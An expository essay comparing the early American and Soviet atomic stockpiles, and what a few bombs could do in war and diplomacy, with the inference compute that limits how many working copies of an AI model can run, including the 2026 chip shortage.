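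The causes differed by country. France had no bombs in service until 1964, when its first nuclear bomber, the Mirage IV, became operational. By then it had been producing plutonium for four years, which suggests that the delay came from developing a usable weapon and an aircraft to carry it. A shortage of fissile material better explains the British and Chinese cases. Until 1956 Britain made its plutonium in two reactors, and China's first bombs depended on a single enrichment plant.

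The five countries differed more after the first year. The American and Soviet stockpiles both grew about thirtyfold between the first and fifth years, while the Chinese one grew about tenfold. The United States had three production reactors running when it tested its first bomb and ordered two more within two years. The Soviet Union had only one running at its first test, but it had ordered its next three 11 months earlier.

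## What a handful of bombs could do in war and diplomacy

A government could use a few atomic bombs to try to win a war, to destroy some of an enemy's cities, or to deter an enemy from going to war. The claim that a first detonation gave a state little usable military capability is most convincing when the aim is to win a war. In the late 1940s American planners thought fighting the Soviet Union would take a hundred bombs or more, and for several years the United States had far fewer.

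### How many bombs the planners wanted

On 15 September 1945, two weeks after Japan's formal surrender, Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent General Groves an estimate that the United States needed at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. The study was still a working paper when Norstad asked for comments (Groves and Norstad, *Atomic Bomb Production*, 1945).

The planners had started from a list of Soviet cities. They allotted 39 bombs to 15 cities for the minimum and 204 bombs to 66 cities for the ideal, or about three per city. They added 20 bombs to each total, ten for enemy bases in the Western Hemisphere and ten for blocking routes such as the Suez and Kiel canals, which made 59 and 224. Based on wartime experience, they then assumed that only 48 percent of the bombs would be effective, since some bombers would crash, miss or be shot down and some bombs would fail.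 Dividing the totals by 0.48 gives 123 and, rounded down, 466.

Groves replied that the number was excessive. He argued that an attacker could put a city out of action without flattening all of it, and that Hiroshima no longer functioned as a city although much of it had escaped total destruction. With one bomb per city and the same losses, the totals would have been 73 and 179.

The plants could not soon supply even the minimum. At the end of September 1945 the United States had enough unused plutonium for about five Nagasaki-type cores. At 20 kg a month, the most Hanford's three reactors could produce, making enough plutonium for 123 cores would have taken until late 1948, and enough for 466 almost 12 years.

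The first joint war plan, from 1946, called for 196 bombs in response to a Soviet attack on American allies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. The planners did not know how many bombs the country had and assumed there would be enough. For 1947, when Truman learned the size of the stockpile, American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) gives an estimate of 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. In July 1948 General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, wanted at least 200 for a single simultaneous attack. The table compares these figures with the official stockpile and adds the two war plans that followed, Trojan and Offtackle.

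| Date | Estimate or plan | Bombs | Official stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Army Air Forces request | 123 to 466 | 9 in June 1946 |
| 1946 | First joint plan, 20 cities | 196 | 9 in June 1946 |
| 1947 | Estimate for defeating the Soviet Union | 400 | 13 in June 1947 |
| July 1948 | Kenney's minimum | 200 | 50 in June 1948 |
| Early 1949 | Trojan, 70 cities | 133 | 170 in June 1949 |
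| January 1950 | Offtackle, 104 targets | 220 | 299 in June 1950 |

In 1946 the United States had about 5 percent of the bombs its war plan called for. By mid-1949 it had more than the later Trojan plan required, partly because the stockpile had grown and partly because Trojan called for a third fewer bombs. Trojan covered more than three times as many cities, but it allowed only about two bombs for each. The 1946 plan had allowed nearly ten, perhaps because the planners expected to lose up to 35 percent of the bombers.

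The planners may have accepted Groves's view of how much damage one bomb could do. They may also have fitted the plan to the supply, as the officers who drew up the 1949 production requirements did. If so, the fact that the stockpile had caught up with the plan is poor evidence that it was large enough to win a war.

### The Harmon committee

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee's report of 12 May 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), gave little reason to hope that bombing would settle a war.

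The committee studied the first phase of Trojan, in which SAC planned to attack the 70 cities in about 30 days. It used target maps and data on Soviet factories to estimate which installations the bombs would destroy and how many people they would kill. It then read studies of the Soviet population and interviewed people with relevant experience to judge the psychological effect. Last, it worked out how the damage and the reaction to it would affect the Soviet armed forces.

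Harmon and colleagues' terms of reference excluded the question of whether the bombers would get through, so they assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of their aim points. Even so, they expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by only 30 to 40 percent, and not permanently. They estimated that up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the 70 cities would die, with another 4 million casualties. That is at most about 20,000 deaths for each of Trojan's 133 bombs. The Soviet Union had won the Second World War despite losing more than 20 million people.

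The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control. Most of the population would probably become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle East. It would weaken later as fuel ran short, because the bombing would hit oil refineries especially hard.

Even so, the officers called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to Soviet war-making capacity, and they wanted the United States to be able to deliver as many bombs as possible. They thought an early attack would help other forces win the war with far fewer Allied casualties.

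The finding that the Soviet Union would not surrender is persuasive because the assumptions favoured the attack, whereas a real offensive would have lost some of its bombs on the way. The figure for industry is less certain, since a study for the Joint Chiefs five months earlier had predicted a fall of more than 50 percent. The psychological conclusions are weaker still, as Harmon and colleagues described them as informed opinion on a controversial subject. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the report but did not think anyone could evaluate such reactions firmly. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, objected to the report and wanted it to put more weight on how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to recover.

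High output of fissile material was therefore necessary for a war against a country as large as the Soviet Union, but probably not sufficient. The committee judged that an arsenal several times the size of the 1948 US arsenal would have supported armies and navies in a long war, not replaced them.

### Getting the bombs to their targets

A bomber needed structural changes to carry an atomic bomb, which weighed more than four tons. The Air Force had 46 modified B-29s at the end of the war, but only 23 still worked at the end of 1946. This was about twice the number of bombs, so aircraft were not yet the main limit. By early 1948 the number of bombs was growing faster than the force that would carry them, and there were modified aircraft for only one bomb group, the 509th. That July Vandenberg asked the Atomic Energy Commission to help him get another 82 modified aircraft.

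The number of modified aircraft then rose sharply, to more than 120 by January 1949. In an April 1950 briefing on SAC, Montgomery (1950) put its strength at 512 bombers, half of them (about 256) equipped for atomic bombs. The stockpile was then approaching 299 bombs.

Crews were scarcer, with only six in SAC trained to drop atomic bombs in January 1948. Later that year Vandenberg asked the aviator Charles Lindbergh to inspect the command. After ten weeks and more than 100 hours of flying with its crews, Lindbergh reported that the average SAC pilot was less skilled than the average airline pilot. Pilots had to learn the jobs of navigators and bombardiers, which left them too little time for their own. Crews practised bombing from 15,000 feet, well below combat altitude, and aimed their radar at special reflectors that enemy cities would not have.

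Assembling the bombs took longer than flying them. In early 1948 a team of 39 people needed two days to prepare one bomb, and training a team took six months. A single team could have prepared about 15 bombs in the first 30 days of a war. Planners doubted that they could have 20 ready in a month, although Los Alamos already had about 50 cores. More plutonium would not have enlarged the attack the United States could have made in those first weeks, because assembly was the limit. The Mark IV bomb later cut assembly time to less than a day.

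Distance was another difficulty. Of the 512 bombers that Montgomery counted, 485 were B-29 and B-50 medium bombers, which could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return. The Air Force needed bases in Britain, the Middle East or Okinawa, and for years it had only vague agreements to use the British ones. Some officers considered one-way missions, which would have brought up to 80 percent of the targets within range. Major General Earle Partridge argued in 1947 that losing the bomber and its crew along with the bomb would be the cheapest method. Another senior officer pointed out that the crews might change the plan on the way.

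The crews also had to find their targets. The 1946 plans gave little more than lists of cities, because the United States had few recent maps or photographs of the Soviet interior. An online forum post by lordroel (2021) contains an unverified copy of what appears to be a SAC briefing from about 1950. According to the briefing, SAC had enough information to attack only 60 of the 123 target areas then on its list. If that is accurate, and planners still allowed about two bombs for each target, SAC could have aimed about 120 bombs at places it knew how to find, well under half of the 1950 stockpile.

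In early 1950 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a team of analysts working for the Joint Chiefs, examined the question that the Harmon committee had left out. It concluded that supply problems and bomber losses ruled out an attack on the scale of Offtackle. It expected 70 to 85 percent of the attacking aircraft to reach their targets, which would deliver 154 to 187 of the 220 bombs, but thought that 30 to 50 percent might not return. The first attack would still have been devastating, but SAC might have had too few aircraft left for many more. These percentages are rough, because the analysts admitted that they knew little about Soviet air defences.

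### The Soviet Union with its first bombs

The Soviet Union was even less able to attack the United States than the United States was to attack it. It had perhaps five bombs in 1950 and 29 at the end of 1951. Its long-range bomber, the Tu-4, was a copy of the B-29 with a similar range, but the Soviet Union had no bases close to the United States, so the Tu-4 could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight. Factory production began only at the end of 1951 and the RDS-3 bomb did not enter service until 1953, so the air force probably had few bombs it could have used at short notice before then.

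Norstad's planners had assumed that half of their own bombs would fail to reach their targets. At that rate, the 29 bombs of December 1951 would have produced about 14 explosions. These would not have defeated the United States, whose factories were an ocean away.

The Soviet Union might have made its bombs useful in a war without attacking the United States. Its bombers could reach Britain, where SAC planned to put most of its medium bombers. In the briefing that lordroel posted, three airfields in eastern England held all 96 of the listed aircraft that could carry atomic bombs, along with three of the teams that assembled the bombs. A few bombs on those airfields could have weakened the American offensive more than the same number on American cities. British leaders understood that the bases made their country a target, which was one reason they wanted a say in how the Americans used them.

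How much this mattered before 1953 depends on how many bombs the Soviet air force could have used and whether it could have struck before the American bombers left. Still, the example shows that counting bombs alone can be misleading, because the value of a small stockpile depends on whether the other side has a few targets it cannot do without.

### Japan's surrender

The first evidence against the second claim comes from August 1945, when the United States used all its finished bombs in four days. The explosions immediately killed about 80,000 people at Hiroshima and 35,000 at Nagasaki, although estimates vary widely, and thousands more died later. The Japanese emperor announced the surrender on 15 August.

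Historians disagree about how far the bombs caused Japan's surrender. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, and invaded Manchuria the next day, hours before the Nagasaki bomb. This ended Japanese hopes that Moscow would help negotiate a peace. Conventional bombing had already burned large parts of Japan's cities, and a naval blockade had cut off much of its food and fuel. Because these events came so close together, historians cannot tell from their order alone which was decisive.

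Japan was also an unusually easy target. It was close to defeat, had weak air defences and could not retaliate in kind. The United States had trained crews and captured islands within range. Two bombs dropped on a strong, undamaged enemy might have prolonged the war instead of ending it.

The bombs destroyed two cities without a large stockpile, whatever part they played in Japan's surrender. But repeating the attack required more cores, and by the end of August 1945 Los Alamos had received only enough plutonium for about two more. Japan's leaders did not know this when they had to decide whether to keep fighting. In June 1946 the United States had nine bombs, which would have destroyed about four cities at one bomb per city and Norstad's rate of losses. For some purposes, that would have been a great deal.

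### Secrecy about the number

American secrecy made it hard for anyone to judge the country's strength. Senator McMahon told an audience in 1949 that he did not know how many bombs the country had. The Federation of American Scientists points out that he had sat on the congressional committee for atomic energy since its creation and had just become its chairman. When General Curtis LeMay, then head of Air Force research, asked about the stockpile in April 1947, Groves replied that he made himself forget the numbers. Forrestal, who was Secretary of the Navy, did not know them either.

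If these men did not know whether the United States had a dozen bombs or a hundred, a foreign government might well have prepared for a hundred. In that case, secrecy gave the United States some of the benefits of an arsenal it had not yet built. But Soviet leaders, thanks to their spies, may have had a better idea of the total than Senator McMahon did.

The secrecy also hurt the United States. War planners based the 1946 plan on bombs that did not exist, and for several years few people in the government knew enough to notice that the stockpile was hardly growing.

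### Berlin, 1948

The Berlin blockade was the clearest test of what so few bombs could do in a crisis. After the war the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied part of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In 1948 the Western powers planned a new currency for their zones, which Soviet leaders saw as a threat to their position in Germany. Soviet forces began to restrict traffic to the city at the end of March and by 24 June had cut off its road, rail and canal links to the West.

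The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Winston Churchill, who was out of office, proposed that the West order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and destroy their cities if they refused (Botting 1985, *From the Ruins of the Reich*). The British and American governments were unwilling to do anything so drastic and chose to supply the city by air.

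In July Truman also sent B-29s to Britain, and newspapers reported that they were there for training. Retired General Carl Spaatz wrote in *Newsweek* that one group of B-29s with atomic bombs would be as powerful as 79,200 older bombers. But none of these B-29s could carry an atomic bomb, and the 509th, whose aircraft could, did not send a unit until July 1949, after the crisis was over. Truman refused to give the Air Force custody of the bombs, and with so few people to assemble them, the United States would have needed weeks to drop even a few dozen.

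Soviet forces never made a serious attempt to shoot down the transport planes. As Cox writes in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, they could not have stopped the airlift without an act of war, and they expected it to fail anyway. The Joint Chiefs also concluded in July that aircraft could not supply the city for long. By the following spring the airlift was clearly working, and in May 1949 the Soviet Union reopened the land routes.

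Some historians attribute Soviet caution partly to the atomic monopoly, and many American officials later believed that the bombers had helped. This is plausible, since Stalin had reason to fear a war in which only the other side had atomic bombs. But he had other reasons to avoid fighting the United States and Britain so soon after the Second World War. He expected the airlift to fail, which is enough to explain why he left it alone at first, but explains his restraint in early 1949 less well.

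If the bomb did restrain Stalin, it did so when the United States had produced little fissile material. His choice depended on whether he believed that some bombs would eventually reach Soviet cities, and whether Berlin was worth that risk. The deterrent effect was narrow, since it did not stop him from starting the blockade, and the United States was itself so wary of war that it would not send an armed convoy along the road to Berlin.

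### How the Soviet test changed American policy

The Soviet test of August 1949 had large political effects before the Soviet Union had anything like an arsenal. American aircraft detected traces of the explosion in early September, and Truman announced it later that month. Hewlett and Duncan trace the argument that followed over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon. At the end of October, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build it. Senior military officers and members of Congress pressed for one, and on 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* credits the Soviet test with giving the project major impetus.

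At the time of that decision the Soviet Union probably had enough plutonium for only about three bombs, but the test mattered because it changed what American leaders expected. In the foreword to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), the economist Raymond Franck explains that American containment policy had assumed a usable Soviet bomb was about ten years away. After the test, the United States could no longer count on a long monopoly.

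The review that followed produced NSC-68, a policy paper that Truman received in April 1950. It urged him to increase military spending to meet the communist threat (Battle, 2026, *Atomic Cowboys*). Franck lists the test, the communist victory in China and the invasion of South Korea as causes of the review, but the invasion came in June, two months after the paper. The invasion can help explain why Truman then paid for rearmament, including the expansion of the plants that October, but not why his advisers had already recommended it. The test did not cause all of the expansion either, since the armed services had asked for many more bombs before the test.

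A first detonation could change another government's policy without a stockpile behind it. The Soviet Union gained little militarily from doing so. The bomb may have made Stalin feel less exposed to American threats, which Shamberg gives as one of Stalin's main reasons for wanting it so badly. But the United States responded by building more bombs, faster, and by 1955 it had more than ten times the estimated Soviet total.

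The test also made deterrence harder for both sides. In 1948 the United States could leave its bombs in storage because the Soviet Union had none to destroy them with. Once both countries had bombs, each had to consider whether enough of its own would survive a surprise attack, and a handful in one or two places might not. More bombs, spread over more bases, offered some protection. In early 1950 American leaders were preparing for the stockpile they expected the Soviet reactors to make possible within a few years, when they also expected the new American plants to be ready.

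## How inference compute sets the number of working copies of an AI model

A company that has trained an AI model can copy its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, as easily as any other file. But every working copy needs chips to run on. The number of copies that can work at once depends on how many chips the company has, how efficiently the chips work and how fast each copy has to run. Engineers call the computing capacity used to run copies inference compute, as opposed to training compute, which is used to create the model.

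Language models read and write text as tokens, fragments that are on average a little shorter than a word. A copy here means one stream of generated tokens, such as a chatbot's side of one conversation, or one agent (a model that carries out a long task step by step, using software tools). Many copies in this sense share a single set of weights on the same chips. If the chips generate *R* tokens a second in total and each copy needs *r*, then

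number of copies = *R* ÷ *r*

### Memory, calculation and bandwidth

The chips first have to hold the weights in memory. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 GB at 16 bits each. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit of computing power, has 80 GB of memory, so holding the model takes at least 11 of them. At 8 bits per weight, six are enough.

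For each token, the chips then perform about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, or 2*N* operations for a model with *N* weights. They also have to read the weights from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts with the simplest case, a single chip working on short texts. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

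time per token = the larger of *pN* ÷ *B* and 2*Nb* ÷ *C*

Here *p* is the number of bytes per weight, *B* the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip can read in a second), *C* the number of operations it can perform in a second, and *b* the batch size (how many copies it runs together). The reading time does not depend on *b*, because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch. Adding copies therefore takes no extra time until the calculation takes as long as the reading. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations and read 3.3 terabytes in a second, so it reaches that point at about 300 copies. With one copy, it would leave more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity idle.

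More chips allow more copies but do much less to speed up any one of them. The chips in a group have to exchange results several times in each layer of the model, and the delays add up. Erdil estimates that eight H100s could run 58 copies of Llama 3.1 405B at 61 tokens a second each. A single copy could reach at most 122 tokens a second, however many H100s were used, and reaching that speed would take 48 of them. Doubling the speed would take about 350 times as many chips per copy.

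The limit on each copy's speed is a reason for caution about some forecasts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that a leading company will run about 1 million copies at the end of 2027 on 6 percent of its computing power, each thinking at 500 words a second, 50 times human speed. The fastest of the five large models in Erdil's full calculation reaches 215 tokens a second. Buying more H100s would not close that gap, so the forecast depends on faster hardware or on models that need much less computation per token.

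### What a training cluster could run

Training costs about three times as much computation per token as generation. As Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, explain, a forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes about 2*N* operations. In training, a backward pass then works out how to adjust the weights and costs about twice as much, for a total of 6*N*. Pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, therefore takes about 6*ND* operations for *D* tokens. If the same cluster of chips ran just as efficiently when generating text, then in the time that training took it could generate

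6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens

The number of copies that the training cluster can run does not depend on the model's size. A larger model needs more computation for each token it generates, but training it in the same time also took a larger cluster.

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same cluster could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. That is enough to run about 116,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. If the company had trained the model over 180 days with half as many chips, the cluster could run only about 58,000 copies. Fifty tokens a second is realistic for a commercial service. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by the nonprofit research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 30 to 35 tokens a second, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at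 50 to 60.

The company might not want to run copies on the whole cluster, since it also needs chips for research and for training the next model. But it probably has other chips that already serve customers. Google attributed 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to inference, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. The copies also don't have to run in one place. Chips that train a model together must exchange updates constantly, but separate groups of chips can answer separate requests without communicating.

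### Why real generation falls short

The figure of 116,000 copies assumes that utilisation (the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into useful work) is the same in training and generation. It is usually higher in training because the chips process long stretches of text at once. In generation, each token depends on the one before it, so the chips must reread the weights at every step.

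Llama 3.1 405B shows how large the difference can be. Training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days would take about 11,700 H100s, assuming they ran at 40 percent of peak throughput. The table applies Erdil's estimates for three ways of running the model to a cluster of that size. The last column converts the total output into the number of copies that could each generate 50 tokens a second.

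| Setup | Chips per group | Copies per group | Tokens per second per copy | Copies on the cluster | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 31 | 80 | 35 | 30,000 | 21,000 |
| 16-bit weights, draft model | 23 | 26 | 71 | 13,000 | 19,000 |
| 8-bit weights, draft model | 8 | 58 | 61 | 85,000 | 103,000 |

In the first setup, the chips reach only about 7 percent of their peak, which cuts the number of copies from 116,000 to 21,000. A draft model is a small, fast model that proposes several tokens ahead. The large model checks them in one pass and keeps those it accepts. Using a draft model here doubles the speed of each copy but does not raise the cluster's total output.

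Changing to 8-bit weights helps much more than one would expect from halving the memory, probably in part because the weights then fit into a single server with eight H100s. At 16 bits they have to be spread over several servers, and the links between servers are much slower than those inside one. But storing the weights less precisely may reduce the quality of the model's output somewhat.

These figures come from a theoretical model and assume short texts, so they are probably optimistic. Epoch AI built a similar model and found that it overestimated the speed of real test systems fivefold on average, although by less for the largest systems. After fitting the model to 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimated that chips achieved 65 percent of their peak arithmetic but only 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth, compared with the 75 percent that Erdil assumes for bandwidth. The cluster in the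 example could therefore run perhaps 20,000 to 100,000 copies on short texts, and fewer if its software was poor.

### Long inputs, sparse models and reinforcement learning

A model must process its input before it writes anything, and each input token also takes about 2*N* operations. If a request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips process nine tokens for every one they generate. The 5.8 million tokens a second in the example would then include about 640,000 output tokens, enough for 13,000 copies. This reduction does not simply multiply with the one for low utilisation, because chips process input efficiently, many tokens at a time.

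The chips store intermediate results in a KV cache so they don't have to process the same text again for every new token. The cache also takes up memory. For Kimi K2.6, a large open model that Epoch AI used as its example, the cache for 8,000 tokens is about 280 MB. For 128,000 tokens it would be about 4.5 GB for each copy, and the chips have to read all of it each time they generate a token.

Epoch AI estimated how much text Kimi K2.6 could generate running on the world's 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips. These newer chips made up about 40 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025.

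| Input per request (tokens) | Tokens generated per second | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million |

Making the input 16 times as long cuts the number of copies to one-fortieth. Agents that write software often work with inputs of 25,000 tokens or more, so the lower rows give a better estimate of how many agents these chips could run.

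Kimi K2.6 is also a sparse model. It has 1 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so each token takes about 64 billion operations. The result of 3*D* still holds as long as *N* means the active weights in both training and generation. But the chips have to hold all the weights, and with a large batch they have to read nearly all of them too. Sparse models divide many of their weights into groups called experts, and different copies need different experts. If each token uses one expert in eight, chosen at random, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 32 copies will need 1 − (7/8)³², or about 99 percent, of the experts. Sparse models are therefore cheap to run in large numbers, but each copy is more expensive when only a few are running.

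The comparison with training changes when training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating a token takes 2*N* operations and learning from it takes another 6*N*. If training includes *G* such tokens, the same total computation could generate 3*D* + 4*G* tokens afterwards. Unless the company buys more chips, the extra training takes longer and does not raise the number of copies that can run at once. But generation takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning, so average utilisation in training is closer to that of ordinary use.

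Reinforcement learning also trains models to reason at length before they answer, which raises the number of tokens per task. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a pattern in which accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute needed. Another approach is to run many attempts in parallel and choose the best or most common answer. If each hard problem takes 100 attempts, a cluster that can run 20,000 copies can work on only 200 problems at a time.

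### Signs of a shortage in 2026

In spring 2026, several companies had more demand for their models than they could serve. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, on "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute." OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Use of the service through which businesses access OpenAI's models had grown from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in late March.

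Anthropic began limiting use at busy times in March. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on the same Wall Street Journal report, says that Anthropic's service for software developers was available 98.95 percent of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for about 23 hours. Established cloud companies usually achieve 99.99 percent, which would be 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. The founder of one software company preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI because of the outages. According to Portfolio's *A mesterséges intelligenciának gondjai támadtak* (2026), outages averaged 30 minutes a day in April, about twice the earlier rate if both figures refer to the same service. GitHub, a Microsoft site for programmers, announced new limits on its coding assistant on 10 April and stopped accepting new subscribers ten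 days later.

Some of these measures would have made commercial sense even if chips had been plentiful. In early April, for example, OpenAI stopped charging businesses a flat price per message for its coding agent and began charging by the token, which brings in more money from heavy users. Chip rental prices are better evidence of a shortage. Renting one of Nvidia's newest chips for an hour cost $4.08 on the open market, up 48 percent in two months. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, raised its prices by more than 20 percent and asked smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

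Companies also restrict their models for safety, such as by refusing dangerous requests or giving a powerful model only to customers they have vetted. These limits would remain even if chips were free. The limits of spring 2026 mostly depended on how much people used the models and when, which suggests the cause was a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic offered double the usual allowance when demand was low, which would make little sense if the aim had been to prevent misuse.

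The companies with the most popular models controlled only a small part of the supply of AI chips, so they could run short even when worldwide capacity exceeded use. Epoch AI estimates that people and companies worldwide were using about 5 billion tokens a second, including input, and that the newer Nvidia chips alone could generate 20 billion from short inputs. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively puts the share of OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. They needed some of that for research and training. Their best models were also probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and agents with long inputs were a growing part of their business.

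Anthropic's response supports this explanation. The company agreed to rent its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, roughly 26 times that of the training cluster in the example. Epoch AI calculates that the full price would exceed Anthropic's total spending on computing in 2025.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

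Anthropic has published a rare figure for how many copies a developer runs for its own work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that these agents were on the company's most-used internal platform, so the total may have been higher.

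Anthropic may have been able to run more agents than this, since it also had customers to serve and may have had no useful work for more agents. The figure also doesn't mean that 30,000 copies were generating text continuously. Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly one every 80 seconds for each agent if 30,000 were running day and night. Agents spend part of that time waiting for programs and tests to finish, and other copies can use the chips in the meantime.

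The monitoring is a safety restriction that screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Those blocks had nothing to do with a shortage of chips, although the screening presumably uses some computing power.

The number of copies also differs from the number of human workers they could replace. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) divided the tokens that OpenAI's chips could process in a day by an estimate of the tokens a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The article on Epoch AI's website gives 7 million workers, but its abstract gives tens of millions. Both figures apply only to the narrow set of tasks that the models could already do. One copy running at 50 tokens a second generates 4.3 million tokens a day, far more than anyone could write, but that volume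 is little guide to how many workers it could replace at tasks it does badly.

### How fast capacity is growing

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. The electrical capacities below are OpenAI's own figures, which Epoch AI used to estimate the equivalent number of H100s.

| End of year | Data centre capacity (gigawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 |
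| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 |

Computing power grew faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work with the same power. OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Worldwide computing power about tripled in 2025, so the two leading developers were increasing their share. They cannot do so for long, because if they start with 20 percent of the world total and quadruple their computing power each year while that total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply.

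Expanding that supply is already very expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

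Epoch AI estimates that the amount of text the world's chips can generate with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold, which helps most with long inputs. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across the industry. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year. But the demand figures do not show how large the models were or how long the inputs were, and part of the growth came from small, cheap models that use few chips. A lasting shortage would also raise prices and push many users towards such models.

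### Cost per token and cost per task

More efficient models can increase the number of copies without new chips. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference fell by 90 percent in 18 months, or 4.6-fold a year. Algorithmic improvements also cut the training computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about two to six each year. These rates should not be multiplied, because better training methods are one reason inference gets cheaper.

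A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities as OpenAI's GPT-5 had the previous August. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, less than a seventh of the price of GPT-5.5, a stronger model. But prices are an imperfect guide to cost. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges, while Kimi's developer sells the model close to cost.

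The cost of a finished task depends on how many tokens it takes as well as the price per token. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write that the cost per task is also falling, but heavy users' bills in 2026 suggest that it is not falling for everyone. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, after accounting for the cost of input. At that rate, running one copy for 24 hours at 50 tokens a second would cost about $260, compared with about $52 for Kimi K2.6.

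At Opus 4.7 list prices, 30,000 copies generating text continuously would cost nearly $8 million a day. Anthropic's own agents presumably cost it much less, since they do not write continuously and Anthropic does not pay list prices. For customers who do, a long run on a hard problem can easily become expensive, especially with many parallel attempts.

The two trends are compatible because they involve different tasks. A task that a model could already do last year usually costs less this year, but people also give newer models longer and harder tasks. If the price of a token falls 4.6-fold while a typical task comes to need ten times as many tokens, the cost of a typical task more than doubles.

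The same arithmetic applies to a new capability when it first appears. If a model needs 100 times the usual computation to solve a certain kind of problem, the company's chips can at first run only a hundredth as many copies on such problems. If efficiency gains alone cut costs 4.6-fold each year, they would remove that disadvantage in about three years. It might take longer, because part of the past fall in cost came from cheaper chips rather than more efficient models, though new chips would shorten the wait.

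## Where the comparison between fissile material and inference compute holds and fails

Fissile material and AI chips are both expensive and slow to make, and several writers on AI policy have compared them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) devote an appendix of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* to what they call the compute–uranium analogy. They wanted to show that governments could track chips much as they track uranium.

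The two industries can be compared stage by stage. Mines and mills produce yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium, and plants enrich it to a low or high level. Factories produce chips, and developers use them to train models below or above some level of capability. Each stage is slow and costly, and inspectors could monitor it. Chips may even be easier to control than fissile material, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each item restricted by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

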